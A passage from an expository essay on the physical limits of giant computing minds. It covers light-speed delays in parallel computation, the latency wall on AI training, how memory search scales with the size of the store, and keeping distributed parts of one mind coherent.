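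Long links may be worthwhile for a long time before those limits apply. *Comparison of local and global computation and its implications* (Ozaktas and Goodman, 1993) compares two ways to calculate how particles spread through a grid. One passes data only between neighbours, while the other uses Fourier transforms, which combine data from the whole grid. The neighbour-only method wins for large enough grids and fast enough devices. In three dimensions, though, Ozaktas and Goodman expected the Fourier method to remain better at any device speed and system size then foreseeable, partly because processors must be spread out anyway to remove heat.

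### When a thousand processors beat a thousandfold speed-up

A light-speed limit can also make parallel machines compare more favorably with a single processor. Bilardi and Preparata (1995), in *Processor-Time Tradeoffs under Bounded-Speed Message Propagation*, showed that p processors can be more than p times as fast as one under such a limit. Without the limit, the speedup should be at most p, because a single processor could do the work of all p processors in turn, taking p times as long.

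But the lone processor also has to reach all their data. For example, a block of a billion memory cells might need each cell updated from its neighbours. A billion processors, one per cell, can do this in a single step because the data each one needs is no further than the adjacent cells. One processor at the centre of the block has to do a billion updates, and the average cell is nearly 500 cell-widths away. According to Preparata, the single processor is slowed by the loss of parallelism and slowed further by the loss of locality, the condition in which a computation needs only data stored nearby.

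A lone processor can recover some of the loss by bringing a group of neighbouring cells close and updating them as many times as possible before moving on. Bilardi and Preparata developed such a method for processors in a line or a flat grid. A companion paper proved that their results were the best possible, so many processors keep part of their advantage whatever method the lone processor uses.

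*Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* acknowledges that real machines sometimes show a small effect like this, because several processors come with more fast memory than one. It argues that a buyer could instead get one processor with a larger fast memory. That works for a desktop computer, but in a very large machine, a larger memory around one processor must also extend farther from it. For work with good locality, the result favours a mind with processors spread through its memory over one with a compact core beside a vast store.

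### How the kind of work changes the answer

Adding separate pairs of numbers needs no communication at all, and Ozaktas and Goodman use it as their extreme example of local work. Independent trials are nearly as easy, since each needs only the question and a way to report success. These are the jobs for which the deadline formula is accurate, and distant hardware adds as much computation as physics allows. (Whether the extra trials are worth much is another matter, because the chance of success levels off.)

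Simulating a physical process on a grid also suits a large machine. Each cell needs only its neighbours' latest values, so a step takes no longer on a planet-sized machine than on a chip. But if the final answer depends on the whole grid, effects still have to cross it. Heat and randomly moving particles spread in a number of steps proportional to the square of the distance. A cube of a billion cells is a thousand cells wide, so heat would take around a million steps to even out across it.

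Matrix multiplication is a harder test because each entry of the result combines a whole row of one table of numbers with a whole column of another. In *Fine-Grained Computation in 3-Space*, Stout (2024) found the best possible times when every number takes up space and signals have limited speed. Two n × n matrices contain about n² numbers, which fill a cube with edges proportional to n^(2/3). Some numbers that have to be combined must start a comparable distance apart, so the multiplication takes time at least proportional to n^(2/3).

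Stout proved that a cube of n² processors can achieve this for ordinary numbers. For matrices a million entries wide, the bound is about 10,000 steps, compared with a million on a flat machine. An idealised computer without distances could finish in a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of n, which is about 20. Stout's method has impractically large constant factors, so these figures show how the time grows, not how long a real machine would take.

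The ordinary-number method depends on shortcuts that use subtraction. Without them, the job needs n³ operations and takes at least n^(3/4) time, or about 32,000 steps in the example. This is the fourth root of the number of operations, as in Fisher's result. Stout reaches this limit by spreading the work over more processors than the input needs, until moving data takes as long as calculating.

A Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies, does relatively little arithmetic per item, but each output depends on every input. If a trillion items are packed into a cube, data must travel at least about 10,000 item-widths. Extra processors therefore soon sit idle waiting for data, as they also do in sorting.

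Distant hardware does not speed up a long serial chain of steps, though it could run other chains at the same time. If a mind's deadline is one second away and its processor takes a billion steps per second, a chain of two billion steps will miss the deadline however many spare processors the mind has.

The kinds of work differ greatly in how much a longer deadline helps, even with unlimited matter. The times below leave out constant factors.

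| Work | Least time in three dimensions | Largest gain from doubling the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| W independent operations | W^(1/4) | 16 times as many operations |
| Sorting or transforming N items | N^(1/3) | 8 times as many items |
| Multiplying n × n matrices of ordinary numbers | n^(2/3) | matrices 2.8 times as wide |
| Simulating N cells step by step until heat evens out | N^(2/3) | 2.8 times as many cells |
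| A chain of L dependent steps | L | a chain twice as long |

### Evidence from supercomputers

Karp and colleagues applied their model to real machines, including Frontier in the United States and Fugaku in Japan. They used the machines' published performance, memory and floor area, and assumed that signals cross each machine at about 1,000 kilometres per second, a three-hundredth of the speed of light. This speed allows for a typical network delay of about a microsecond.

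On plain arithmetic, Frontier is more than twice as fast as Fugaku and occupies a fifth of the space. Yet Fugaku is 14 per cent faster on a test that solves large systems of equations by repeatedly combining totals from the whole machine. The model put Fugaku's lead at 18 per cent on an idealised version of this work. But it overstated both machines' speeds more than fourfold, giving 73 petaflops (thousand trillion operations per second) for Fugaku and 62 for Frontier, against measured values of 16 and 14. The model was therefore roughly right about the machines' relative speeds, but a single comparison can't establish that it would hold for far larger machines.

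Their most useful result for very large minds is about how much denser hardware helps. They modelled a flat computer made of Nvidia A100 chips laid side by side, with signals travelling at light speed, and then made the material a billion times denser in processing, memory and bandwidth. The best achievable speed for Fourier transforms and for solving systems of equations rose only about a thousandfold. Of the jobs they modelled, only matrix multiplication could improve further.

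The flat version of the deadline formula gives the same number. For a fixed amount of work proportional to qT³, making q a billion times larger cuts T by a factor of a thousand, the cube root of a billion. In a solid machine the fourth root applies, so the same improvement would cut T by a factor of only about 180. Better computronium helps with urgent questions, but by much less than the increase in its operation count.

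### The latency limit on training AI models

Training a large AI model has a deadline and takes many steps that must run one after another. At each step, the model processes a batch of text, the computers work out how to adjust its parameters, and the next step starts from the adjusted model. Within a step, data pass through the model's layers in order and then back again. Developers rarely let a run last more than six months, because the hardware and methods would go out of date.

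*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, November 2024) estimates how large a three-month training run could be. With 2024 technology, chips would start to spend much of their time waiting for data in runs of more than about 10²⁸ arithmetic operations (FLOP). Beyond about 10³¹ FLOP, delays would make a three-month run impossible however many chips a developer bought.

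Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a companion article from the research organisation where Erdil worked, gives a simple derivation of this "latency wall". It assumes that a model with N parameters trains on 20N tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each batch has B tokens, training takes 20N/B steps. Each step involves about four exchanges of data between chips per layer, so a model with L layers and a delay of t per exchange needs at least 4Lt per step. To finish within a time T,

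N ≤ TB/(80Lt).

A model with 120 layers, trained for three months with a delay of nine microseconds and batches of four million tokens, can have at most about 400 trillion parameters. Training a model of that size takes two billion steps of just over four milliseconds each and about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP in total.

By 2026 the largest runs had moved closer to these limits. The largest training run known to Epoch AI in 2024 had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch's 2026 figures put Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶, and *My picture of the present in AI*, a page on LessWrong, includes an estimate of about 10²⁷ for the 2026 models Mythos and Spud. That estimate is based on a cluster equivalent to 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips, running for three months at 40 per cent of capacity. If training compute keeps growing about fivefold a year, runs will grow from 10²⁷ to 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in just under two years and reach 2 × 10³¹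 in about six.

The wall has probably moved outwards since 2024, because it depends heavily on batch size. Larger batches reduce the number of sequential steps, but past a certain size they waste data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the useful batch size grows roughly with the cube root of the model's size, and that the number of layers grows almost as fast, so the two effects nearly cancel.

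Later work suggests that batches can grow faster. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, found that the largest efficient batch increases during training. By starting with small batches and enlarging them, they trained a billion-parameter model to slightly better results than the original run, with 43 per cent fewer steps. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, found that the best batch size grows with the number of training tokens to the power 0.57. Other formulas Schaipp compares have exponents from 0.38 to 0.69, all above one third.

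At the 2024 wall, a model would train on eight quadrillion tokens. For that run, Schaipp's formula gives a best batch size of about 670 million tokens instead of four million. The run would need 12 million steps instead of two billion, and its delays would add up to about 14 hours instead of three months. But this applies the formula far beyond the training runs it is based on, and the steepest of the other formulas gives a batch eleven times larger. The 2026 evidence therefore suggests that 10³¹ FLOP is too low as a hard limit, but it doesn't establish a new one.

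Developers could also raise the limit by allowing more time. In the simple derivation, the largest possible model grows in proportion to the length of the run, and total FLOP grows with the square of the model's size, so doubling the time quadruples the limit. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI, which thinks overall growth might slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Training methods that only rarely synchronise distant clusters would also raise the limit.

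In a cluster that fits inside one building, the travel time of light accounts for little of the nine-microsecond delay, since light covers 2.7 kilometres in that time. But a cluster at the wall, finishing 2 × 10³¹ FLOP in three months, would need more than a billion H100 chips even if they never sat idle. Packed as closely as in the Nvidia system that Karp and colleagues modelled, the chips would cover a square about six kilometres wide, which light takes 20 microseconds to cross. The frequent exchanges between layers would have to stay within groups of neighbouring chips. Signals would need to cross the whole cluster only when the groups combined their results at the end of each four-millisecond step, so the 20-microsecond delay would matter little.

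## Whether more memory makes search slower

In *M-Brain memories*, Bradbury (1999) expected giant minds to accumulate memories as they age, and so have to enlarge their stores or discard some memories. Discarding memories looks more attractive if a larger store also takes longer to search.

### The cube-root rule

Suppose a processor sits at the centre of a ball of memory that holds ρ bits per unit of volume. M bits then fill a ball of radius

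R = (3M/4πρ)^(1/3).

A ball holding eight times the memory at the same density is only twice as wide. If the processor is at the centre of a ball of radius R, a request to the edge and its answer, both travelling at the speed of light c, take 2R/c. A randomly chosen item is on average three quarters of the way out, so the average wait is 1.5R/c. A processor at a random place in the ball waits 37 per cent longer on average than one at the centre.

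At Sandberg's density for molecular memory (5 × 10²¹ bits per cubic centimetre, or about ten atoms per bit), 10²⁴ bits fill a ball 3.6 centimetres in radius, slightly larger than a tennis ball. A round trip from centre to edge at light speed takes about 0.24 nanoseconds. Sandberg's planet-sized Zeus could store up to 10⁴⁷ bits. At the same density, they would fill a ball slightly smaller than the Moon, and the round trip would take about 11 milliseconds. Increasing the memory by a factor of 10²³ therefore makes the round trip about 46 million times longer.

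The exponent of one third applies only if the memory fills all three dimensions. Milani's *Efficient Execution of Sequential Instruction Streams by Physical Machines* gives the general rule that M bits in d dimensions need a radius that grows at least as fast as M^(1/d). For flat storage the exponent is one half, so quadrupling the memory is enough to double the distance. If Zeus's 10⁴⁷ bits lay in a disc one micrometre thick, the disc would be wider than Saturn's orbit and a round trip from centre to edge would take 4.7 hours.

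Solid storage would reach the same exponent in the extreme case. Aaronson and Ambainis, in *Quantum Search of Spatial Regions*, describe the holographic principle, which limits the information in a region by its surface area, at about 1.4 × 10⁶⁹ bits per square metre. Surface area grows with the square of the radius, so at this limit the radius grows with the square root of the memory. The Moon-sized store is about 35 orders of magnitude below the limit. (A ball of radiation that stays clear of collapse into a black hole does worse still. Its capacity grows only as the radius to the power 1.5, so the exponent is two thirds.)

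It is less clear how well the rule describes existing computers. Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued in *Memory access is O(N^[1/3])* that it describes them surprisingly well. His evidence was a chart of how long a typical laptop takes to reach its registers, caches (small, fast memories near the processor) and main memory. The cube root fits the chart closely, but this is weak evidence because the figures came from a chatbot rather than measurements.

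Historical data don't follow the rule. Rome, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?*, estimate from textbook data that the capacity of DRAM, the usual kind of main memory, has grown by 24 per cent a year since 2000, while its access speed has improved by 3 per cent a year. Over twenty years, that makes the memory 74 times as large and access 1.8 times as fast. The rule assumes a fixed density, but engineers have added memory without adding distance by shrinking the components. According to Dayo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of Memory*, manufacturers can no longer do this with the cells of SRAM, the faster memory in caches.

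The speed of light is not yet the main cause of delay. Ignatchenko (2013), in *Hard Upper Limit on Memory Latency*, calculated that 2¹⁰⁰ bytes, stored at one silicon atom per bit, would fill a ball 3.7 metres in radius, and light would take 25 nanoseconds to travel from the centre to the edge and back. With a thousand atoms per bit, the round trip would take 250 nanoseconds. Ignatchenko concluded that silicon is already very close to the physical limit, but this relies on a figure of 1 to 1.5 nanoseconds for DDR3 memory, which is the time between successive transfers, not the much longer wait for a requested item. Milani more plausibly holds that modern machines are still far from the physical limits, but that slow connections between their parts already have similar effects.

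### How the kind of search changes the scaling

Suppose the Moon-sized store holds 10⁴⁴ items of a thousand bits each. If the processor already knows an item's address, it needs one round trip to fetch it, which takes 8.4 milliseconds on average. This time grows with the cube root of the number of items.

If the processor doesn't know the address, it can use an index, in which each entry narrows the search and gives the location of the next entry to read. Milani calls this an address dependence. It is especially slow because the processor can't send the second request until the first answer arrives. A binary index halves the possibilities at each step, so 10⁴⁴ items need about 146 steps. If the entries are scattered at random through the ball, the search takes about 1.2 seconds.

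Reading a block of entries at a time shortens the search. Lecture notes from MIT show that with B entries per block, the number of reads is about the logarithm of the number of items to base B + 1. With blocks of 8,000 entries, the Moon-sized store needs about 12 reads, which take a tenth of a second.

A better layout removes most of the remaining delay. The upper levels of an index are very small, so the owner can keep them beside the processor. Each level has 1/8,000 as many entries as the one below it, and therefore fits into a ball a twentieth as wide. The waits add up to

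1 + 1/20 + 1/400 + …,

or about 1.05 times the wait for the last level alone. The whole search takes about 9 milliseconds, and its time grows with the cube root of the memory, with no extra logarithm.

When no index helps answer a question, the search has to check every item. One processor can speed this up by reading in blocks. In an example from the MIT notes, reading 256 million items from a disk that takes a millisecond per access takes 71 hours one item at a time, but 32 seconds in blocks of 8,000. The processor also knows every address in advance, so it can send new requests before the old answers arrive. The distance to memory then adds only one delay, at the start. Without this overlap, the time grows as the number of items to the power 4/3. Even with both methods, one processor checking an item every nanosecond would take 3 × 10²⁷ years to go through the Moon-sized store.

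The answer changes if there are processors throughout the memory. The question spreads outwards from the centre, every processor checks the items beside it, and any match is sent back. With 10³⁸ processors, about twice as many as Zeus has nodes, each has a million items to check. Checking them at one per nanosecond takes a millisecond, and the whole search, including travel, takes about 12 milliseconds. The number of processors grows with the store, so only the travel time increases. The drawback is that every search reads the whole store, while a lookup through an index takes a dozen reads.

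A quantum computer could search with fewer processors. Grover's algorithm finds one marked item among n in about √n queries instead of about n, but each query takes time to travel through a large memory. Aaronson and Ambainis showed that a quantum searcher still gains speed on a flat grid, contrary to an earlier conclusion by the physicist Paul Benioff. He reasoned that each of the √n queries would need about √n steps to cross the grid and return, which would cancel the gain. Their method divides the region into smaller parts and searches within them, so most of the movement is over short distances. It takes time proportional to √n in three dimensions and only a logarithmic factor more on a flat grid.

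For 10⁴⁴ items, that is about 10²² steps, which would take roughly 300,000 years at a nanosecond each, ignoring constant factors. This is far less time than the single ordinary processor would need, but far more than 12 milliseconds. Aaronson and Ambainis discuss the objection that a memory of n items needs n computing elements anyway, so its owner could search with all of them in parallel. They reply that most of those elements might be passive, storing data but not processing it. The quantum method is therefore useful for a large store with few active processors.

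| Search in three dimensions | Growth in time | With 1,000 times as many items |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup by address | n^(1/3) | 10 times as long |
| Index with its upper levels near the processor | n^(1/3) | 10 times |
| Index scattered through the memory | n^(1/3) log n | somewhat more than 10 times |
| Scan by one processor, overlapping its requests | n | 1,000 times |
| Scan by one processor, one request at a time | n^(4/3) | 10,000 times |
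| Scan by processors throughout the memory | n^(1/3) | 10 times |
| Search by one quantum searcher | n^(1/2) | 32 times |

Other quantum algorithms rely on a memory that can look up many addresses at once, in superposition. Designers often say that a lookup in this quantum random access memory takes time proportional to the logarithm of the memory's size. In *Fundamental causal bounds of quantum random access memories*, Wang, Alexeev and colleagues (2023) object, as Vitanyi did about trees of processors, that the parts take up space. With steps of a millisecond and parts a micrometre apart, they find that lookup time can stay logarithmic for at most about 10²⁴ qubits in three dimensions, or 10¹⁰ in a line. A larger memory could still work, but more slowly than the logarithm implies. A faster clock lowers these limits, because signals travel less far in each step.

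A memory can answer more requests per second as it grows, even though the farthest items take longer to reach. Milani designed a memory with M locations that can handle requests at a rate proportional to M^(2/3) in three dimensions. Making it eight times larger doubles the wait for the farthest item but lets the memory answer four times as many requests in each step. A mind with many separate questions would therefore gain from the larger memory even if it didn't keep the items it needed nearby.

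### Keeping popular items close

The cube-root rule applies to looking up a randomly chosen item, but few owners use their memories at random. If new material goes around the outside of the old, the old items stay where they are and take exactly as long to look up as before. The owner can ignore the new material whenever it isn't needed.

How much this helps on average depends on how unevenly the requests fall. Suppose the owner ranks the items by popularity and puts the most popular nearest the processor. The nearest i items fill a ball whose radius is proportional to i^(1/3), so the time to reach the i-th item is proportional to i^(1/3). Suppose also that the owner requests the i-th item in proportion to i^(−s), where a larger s means that a few items get more of the requests. The average access time for N items is then proportional to

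(1^(1/3−s) + 2^(1/3−s) + … + N^(1/3−s)) / (1^(−s) + 2^(−s) + … + N^(−s)).

A sum of the powers i^(−a) stays finite as N grows only if a is greater than 1. In the upper sum a is s − 1/3, so that sum stays finite only when s is greater than 4/3. The lower sum then stays finite too, and the average access time approaches a fixed value however much memory the owner adds. When s is exactly 4/3, the average grows with the logarithm of N. When s is between 1 and 4/3, it grows as N^(4/3−s), and when s is below 1, it grows with the cube root of N, as it does for items chosen at random.

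The table gives the average access time as a multiple of the time for the most popular item.

| s | A billion items | A trillion items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (all equally popular) | 750 | 7,500 |
| 1 | 141 | 1,060 |
| 1.2 | 20 | 52 |
| 4/3 | 5.9 | 7.8 |
| 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

For flat storage the time to reach the i-th item grows as i^(1/2), and the threshold rises from 4/3 to 3/2.

Ordinary text falls below this threshold, because its word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law with s close to 1. If a giant mind used its memories in the same way, its average access time would keep rising as it learned more. Storing a thousand times as many items would make the average access time about 7.5 times as long. Nobody knows what s would be for such a mind.

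A rising average isn't necessarily a loss, though. In this example, the mind can reach each of the first billion items as quickly as before. The average rises because the mind now also retrieves distant items that it didn't have before. Those take longer to retrieve, but without them it might have to work out the answers again or go without. If it has a deadline, it can ignore memory that is too far away to use in time, as it can with distant processors.

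The calculation also assumes that the owner knows which items will be popular. Ordinary computers approximate this by keeping copies of recently used data in their caches, and Ignatchenko expects caching to greatly reduce average delays for most common patterns of use. A mind whose interests changed suddenly would have to wait while it moved a new set of memories inwards.

### When a larger table slows the work

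Placement can't help when every item is equally likely to be needed next. This is often true in cryptography, because the data that select the items look random. Buterin describes a common shortcut for calculations that take one bit of input at a time, in which the programmer computes the results for every possible group of bits in advance and stores them in a table. Using groups of 8 bits takes a table of 256 entries for each step and cuts the number of steps to an eighth, while using groups of 16 takes 65,536 entries for each step and cuts the number to a sixteenth.

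A larger lookup table can save steps but still slow a program down, because each lookup takes longer. Buterin tested this on code for arithmetic in binary fields, a number system used in cryptography, and found that a 128-megabyte table gave faster results than an 8-gigabyte one. Both fitted into main memory, but only the smaller one fitted into the cache, and its faster access saved more time than the extra steps took. The result agrees with the cube-root rule. The larger table is 64 times the size, so each lookup should take about four times as long. If it halves the number of lookups, the work takes about twice as long overall.

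Under the rule, the total time with a table of N entries is proportional to N^(1/3)/log N. Buterin points out that the best size is always between the smallest possible table and the largest, and that exactly where depends on the constants. The formula alone gives a best size of only about 20 entries, because it leaves out the work that each step needs besides the lookup. If that work takes as long as reaching an item at the edge of a million-entry table, the best size rises to about 55,000 entries.

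A similar test applies to any method that uses extra memory to save steps. If accesses are spread evenly and take up most of the time, using eight times the memory is worthwhile only if it at least halves the number of steps. The test is stricter for flat memory, where four times the memory already doubles the wait for each access.

Most types of problem don't force a choice between fewer steps and less memory. Rome and colleagues reviewed more than 800 algorithms for 118 important types of problem. For 17 per cent of the types, getting the fewest steps means using more memory than necessary, and that share has risen by about 1.8 percentage points per decade. For the other 83 per cent, a single known algorithm is at least as good as any other on both counts. But the survey mostly uses a standard model of computing in which every memory access takes the same time. If access slowed as memory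 grew, some algorithms with the fewest steps would no longer be the fastest. Rome and colleagues note that, in practice, an algorithm that needs less memory can sometimes keep its data in the cache.

For some tasks, arranging the memory cleverly does little to help. Aggarwal, Alpern and colleagues, in *Model for Hierarchical Memory*, studied computers with several levels of memory, each larger and slower than the last. They proved that simulating a circuit has inherently poor locality, so a program gets little reuse from each item it brings into fast memory.

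In Buterin's case, the machine got slower when the program used all 8 gigabytes of memory, not simply because the memory was there, and the remedy was to leave most of it empty. Extra memory does direct harm only if the owner can't leave it unused.

### Displaced, missing and mistaken memories

Adding memory can slow search by pushing old items farther away. If a store grows eightfold and a mind scatters everything through it at random, the old items end up twice as far away on average. The mind can prevent this by keeping the old items close when the new ones are less useful. When the new items are just as useful, some old items have to move outwards. Doubling the number of items that a mind uses equally often makes the average wait 26 per cent longer, however it arranges them.

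Confirming that something is absent also takes longer in a larger store. A mind checking whether it has met a certain face can stop at the first match, but to be sure it hasn't, it must consult a complete index or search the whole store. With a well-arranged index, the extra delay grows only as the cube root of the store's size. Making the store a thousand times larger adds ten steps to a search of a binary index and less than one to a search of an index with blocks of 8,000 entries, so the growth of the index itself is a minor problem.

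False matches can be a more serious problem. Suppose a mind searches by a vague description that fits one unrelated item in a billion. In a store of a million items, it will get a false match about once in a thousand searches. In a store of a trillion, it will get about a thousand false matches in every search. A more exact description reduces that number. If each extra yes-or-no detail rules out half of the false matches, 20 more details make up for a millionfold growth in the store. A mind that doesn't remember those details may never find the right item.

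Current search systems have a related problem. Many of them use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a document or a question. The system calculates every document's embedding in advance and returns the documents whose embeddings are closest to the question's. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) asked how long the lists must be so that, for every possible group of k documents out of n, some question retrieves that group. They cite earlier evidence that shorter embeddings give more false matches, especially in larger collections.

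Their proof treats each embedding as an arrow of length 1 in a space with d dimensions, where d is the number of numbers in the list. The score of a document is higher the more closely its arrow lines up with the question's. Suppose that every wanted document has to score at least 2γ more than every unwanted one. Two questions that retrieve different groups must then lie at least 2γ apart, so a ball of radius γ around each question doesn't overlap with the others. All these balls fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ, which has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of them. The number of possible groups, written C(n, k), can't be larger than this, which gives

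d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ).

For a fixed k, this minimum grows only with the logarithm of the collection's size. With γ at 0.1, which is close to typical practice, retrieving any 100 documents from a million needs at least 425 numbers per embedding, and retrieving any 100 from 100 billion needs at least 905. The minimum rises faster with the number of documents retrieved at once. Retrieving any 1,000 from 100 billion needs at least 8,098 numbers per embedding, about twice as many as the largest embeddings in research use.

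In practice, the length of the embeddings has to grow faster than the logarithm of the collection's size. Weller and colleagues adjusted embeddings directly to fit the correct answers, which is easier than anything a working system has to do, and looked for the largest collection in which every pair of documents could still be retrieved. They extended the curve from their small experiments and estimated a limit of about 4 million documents for embeddings of 1,024 numbers and 250 million for embeddings of 4,096. On this curve, the length has to grow roughly with the cube root of the number of documents.

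They also tested 2025 embedding models on 50,000 short documents that list what people like, with questions such as who likes apples. Each question had two right answers. The models struggled to get even 20 per cent of the right answers into their top 100 results. A keyword search was nearly perfect, but on a small version of the test its score fell by almost 90 per cent when synonyms replaced the original words. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that could read all 46 documents in the small version together with the questions, answered all 1,000 correctly.

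The bound therefore applies to compressed summaries of fixed length, and a mind can avoid it by comparing the question directly with each document. This takes much more work per document, so search engines normally do it only for a short list of candidates. A very large mind with processors throughout its memory might be able to do it for every document, at least for its most important questions.

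### Splitting memory into local slices

Computer designers already disagree about whether to build one large memory or many small ones. Several recent proposals would connect many processors to a shared pool of terabytes or even petabytes. Dayo and colleagues argue instead for splitting the memory into slices and attaching each slice closely to a processor.

Their argument is about energy and bandwidth as well as delay. Moving a bit between a processor and memory on the same piece of silicon takes about 5 femtojoules (quadrillionths of a joule), and the connection can carry 131 terabytes per second. If the memory is on a separate chip across a circuit board, moving a bit takes about 10,000 femtojoules, and the connection carries 0.1 terabytes per second per chip. Distance explains only part of the difference. Connections across a board are also much thicker, so fewer of them fit.

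In Dayo and colleagues' design, each processor keeps its private data in its own slice of memory, micrometres away. Data that several processors share go into somewhat slower memory in the same package. Terabytes of memory can't fit inside a chip package, so ordinary DRAM still holds very large data sets and data that programs rarely use. Software has to assign data to each kind of memory, and Dayo and colleagues accept that processors may sometimes sit idle as a result.

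*Memory Slices* (2018) proposed a similar building block, in which each slice of memory has its own processing. Each added slice brings both a processor and nearby memory, so the bandwidth between processors and memory grows in proportion to the computing power. This arrangement lets a Moon-sized store answer a query in 12 milliseconds instead of 10²⁷ years. Buterin makes the same point about specialised chips. If a task breaks into many highly local parts, the access time within each part doesn't depend on the size of the whole machine.

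Slices don't shorten the trip to an item in another slice. The owner can put copies of unchanging records wherever they are needed, though this takes some extra storage. When a record does change, the owner has to update every copy, and the update reaches a distant slice no sooner than an answer from the original would have.

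## Whether one mind can stay coherent across long delays

A mind holds two versions of the same memory while an update travels to a distant copy. Whether this does harm depends on what the mind's parts need to share. Coherence is the degree to which separated parts share up-to-date beliefs, memory and aims, and so act as one mind. Delay affects beliefs, memory and aims very differently.

Parts agree on the current state if they would give the same answer to a question about the present, such as which plan the mind is following. They share a store of knowledge if whatever one part learns eventually reaches the others. They have common aims if they would work towards the same outcomes even without another message. A submarine crew out of radio contact may share its government's aims while knowing nothing of its latest decisions. (Quantum coherence is a different matter. It is a relation between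 the possible states of a quantum system that lets them interfere with one another, and a mind that runs on ordinary computers doesn't need it.)

### The price of agreement

Suppose a mind has two halves, A and B, ten light-minutes (180 million kilometres) apart. Each takes a billion steps per second and holds a copy of the mind's current plan. At noon A changes the plan and sends the new version to B. It arrives at 12:10, after B has taken 600 billion steps under the old plan. B confirms at once, and the confirmation reaches A at 12:20, after A has taken 1.2 trillion steps without knowing whether B had received the change.

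If B makes its own change at 12:05, the two messages cross. B learns of A's change at 12:10 and A learns of B's at 12:15, and they need a rule to decide which plan stands.

Better software can't remove the delay. B has to hear from A to be sure what the plan was at noon. It can ask, and wait 20 minutes for the reply. If the halves have synchronised clocks and A reports every change, B only has to wait until 12:10, when news of anything A changed by noon will have arrived. If A instead asks for B's consent before each change, A has to wait.

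Even the order of distant events can be ambiguous. In *Quantifying and Generalizing the CAP Theorem*, Lee, Bateni and colleagues (2021) give the example of two posts on a website, one from London and one from Singapore. Light takes about 32 milliseconds to travel between the two cities. If the clocks put the posts 10 milliseconds apart, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which came first, and none of them is wrong. The order is ambiguous in the same way when A and B each make a change less than ten minutes apart. The halves can settle the order by convention, for example by treating the change with the earlier timestamp as the first.

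A divided system therefore has to choose between answering now on old data and waiting for new data. The CAP theorem, which Eric Brewer proposed in 2000 and Gilbert and Lynch proved in 2002, describes this choice. No system can have all three of consistency (all parts agree on the shared data), availability (every part responds to requests) and partition tolerance (the system keeps working when the links between its parts fail). Since designers can't choose whether links fail, in practice they choose between consistency and availability while the links are down.

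Lee and colleagues extend the theorem to links that work but are slow, and treat a broken link as one with an infinite delay. Their result is

A = max(L − C, O),

where A is the longest a user may have to wait for an answer, L is the latency, C is how long the parts may disagree, and O is the time a part needs to deal with earlier events of its own. If O is negligible, the halves in the example can have perfect agreement and ten-minute waits, or four minutes of disagreement and six-minute waits, or ten minutes of disagreement and no wait at all. L includes errors in the clocks, so a badly set clock does as much harm as extra distance.

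*A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015) gives minimum times for reads and writes that hold for any algorithm. Under linearizability, a strict standard in which every part sees the same sequence of reads and writes, both take time proportional to the communication delay if the clocks are not synchronised.

Failures also make agreement harder. Takahashi cites the FLP impossibility result of 1985, under which a single failed part can prevent the others from being sure of reaching agreement in finite time, because they can't tell a dead part from one whose messages are late. The proof assumes that messages can take arbitrarily long, so it is less of a problem for halves that know how far apart they are. A could give up on B if a question went unanswered for 25 minutes, although B might still be working with a broken transmitter. Takahashi applies these limits both to one agent spread over a large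 region and to copies that an agent stations elsewhere, and accepts that waiting longer often gets around them but slows the response.

### Sharing knowledge without agreeing on the present

A shared store of knowledge tolerates delay much better, because some updates need no agreed order. If A and B each add the asteroids they find to a running total, the total comes out the same whatever order the additions arrive in. Lee and colleagues contrast this with replacing a value, where order matters because the last change wipes out the others.

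The order in which evidence arrives need not affect the conclusion. Suppose both halves start out giving a claim a 50 per cent chance of being true. A then sees evidence that favours it by 8 to 1, and B sees independent evidence against it by 4 to 1. Until they exchange messages, A gives the claim an 89 per cent chance and B gives it 20 per cent. Once each has the other's evidence, the odds are 2 to 1 and both give it 67 per cent, whichever message arrived first. This requires that they interpret evidence the same way and never count a piece of it twice.

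The order in which messages arrive matters when one refers to another. In an example from Lee and colleagues, Sally posts that her son is missing and later that he is safe, to which Joe replies "That's good news". A reader who receives Joe's reply before Sally's second post will think Joe is pleased about the disappearance. A mind that assembled its memories out of order like this would draw false conclusions even if every report were true.

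The remedy is causal consistency, meaning that no part sees an effect before its cause. One way to achieve it is to attach to each message a list of how much of every other part's history had reached the sender. In the worst case the list has one entry for each part, so a mind with a billion parts would attach a billion numbers to every message. Timestamps take up far less room, but a part then has to wait until no earlier message can still be on its way.

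Many databases guarantee only eventual consistency, in which all the copies become identical at some point after the changes stop. A mind that keeps learning would never reach that point, but its parts could still have nearly everything in common. If messages between two parts took ten minutes, each would lack only what the other had learned in the last ten minutes.

### How far a human-speed mind could stretch

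A mind can also keep its parts in agreement by acting slowly. Sandberg estimates that a human-speed mind could extend for about 30,000 kilometres, the distance light travels in a tenth of a second, before delay slowed it. The estimate is based on the hundreds of milliseconds that a human mind takes to act as a whole. Faster processors would not raise the limit, because the estimate already allows for infinitely fast ones.

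The 30,000-kilometre estimate is generous, because a signal can cross that distance only once in a tenth of a second. On Sandberg's figures, a signal crosses the human brain in about a millisecond, so it could make a hundred crossings in the same time. If human thought needs all hundred, the limit drops to 300 kilometres. The right figure is probably between the two, since many of the brain's long fibres take much longer than a millisecond to carry a signal across it.

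The limit shrinks in proportion as the mind speeds up, so a mind a million times faster than a person could extend only 30 metres. To span the gap between A and B, a mind would have to run about 6,000 times slower than a person, so it would take an hour and 40 minutes to think what a person thinks in a second.

### Whether copies drift apart as cultures do

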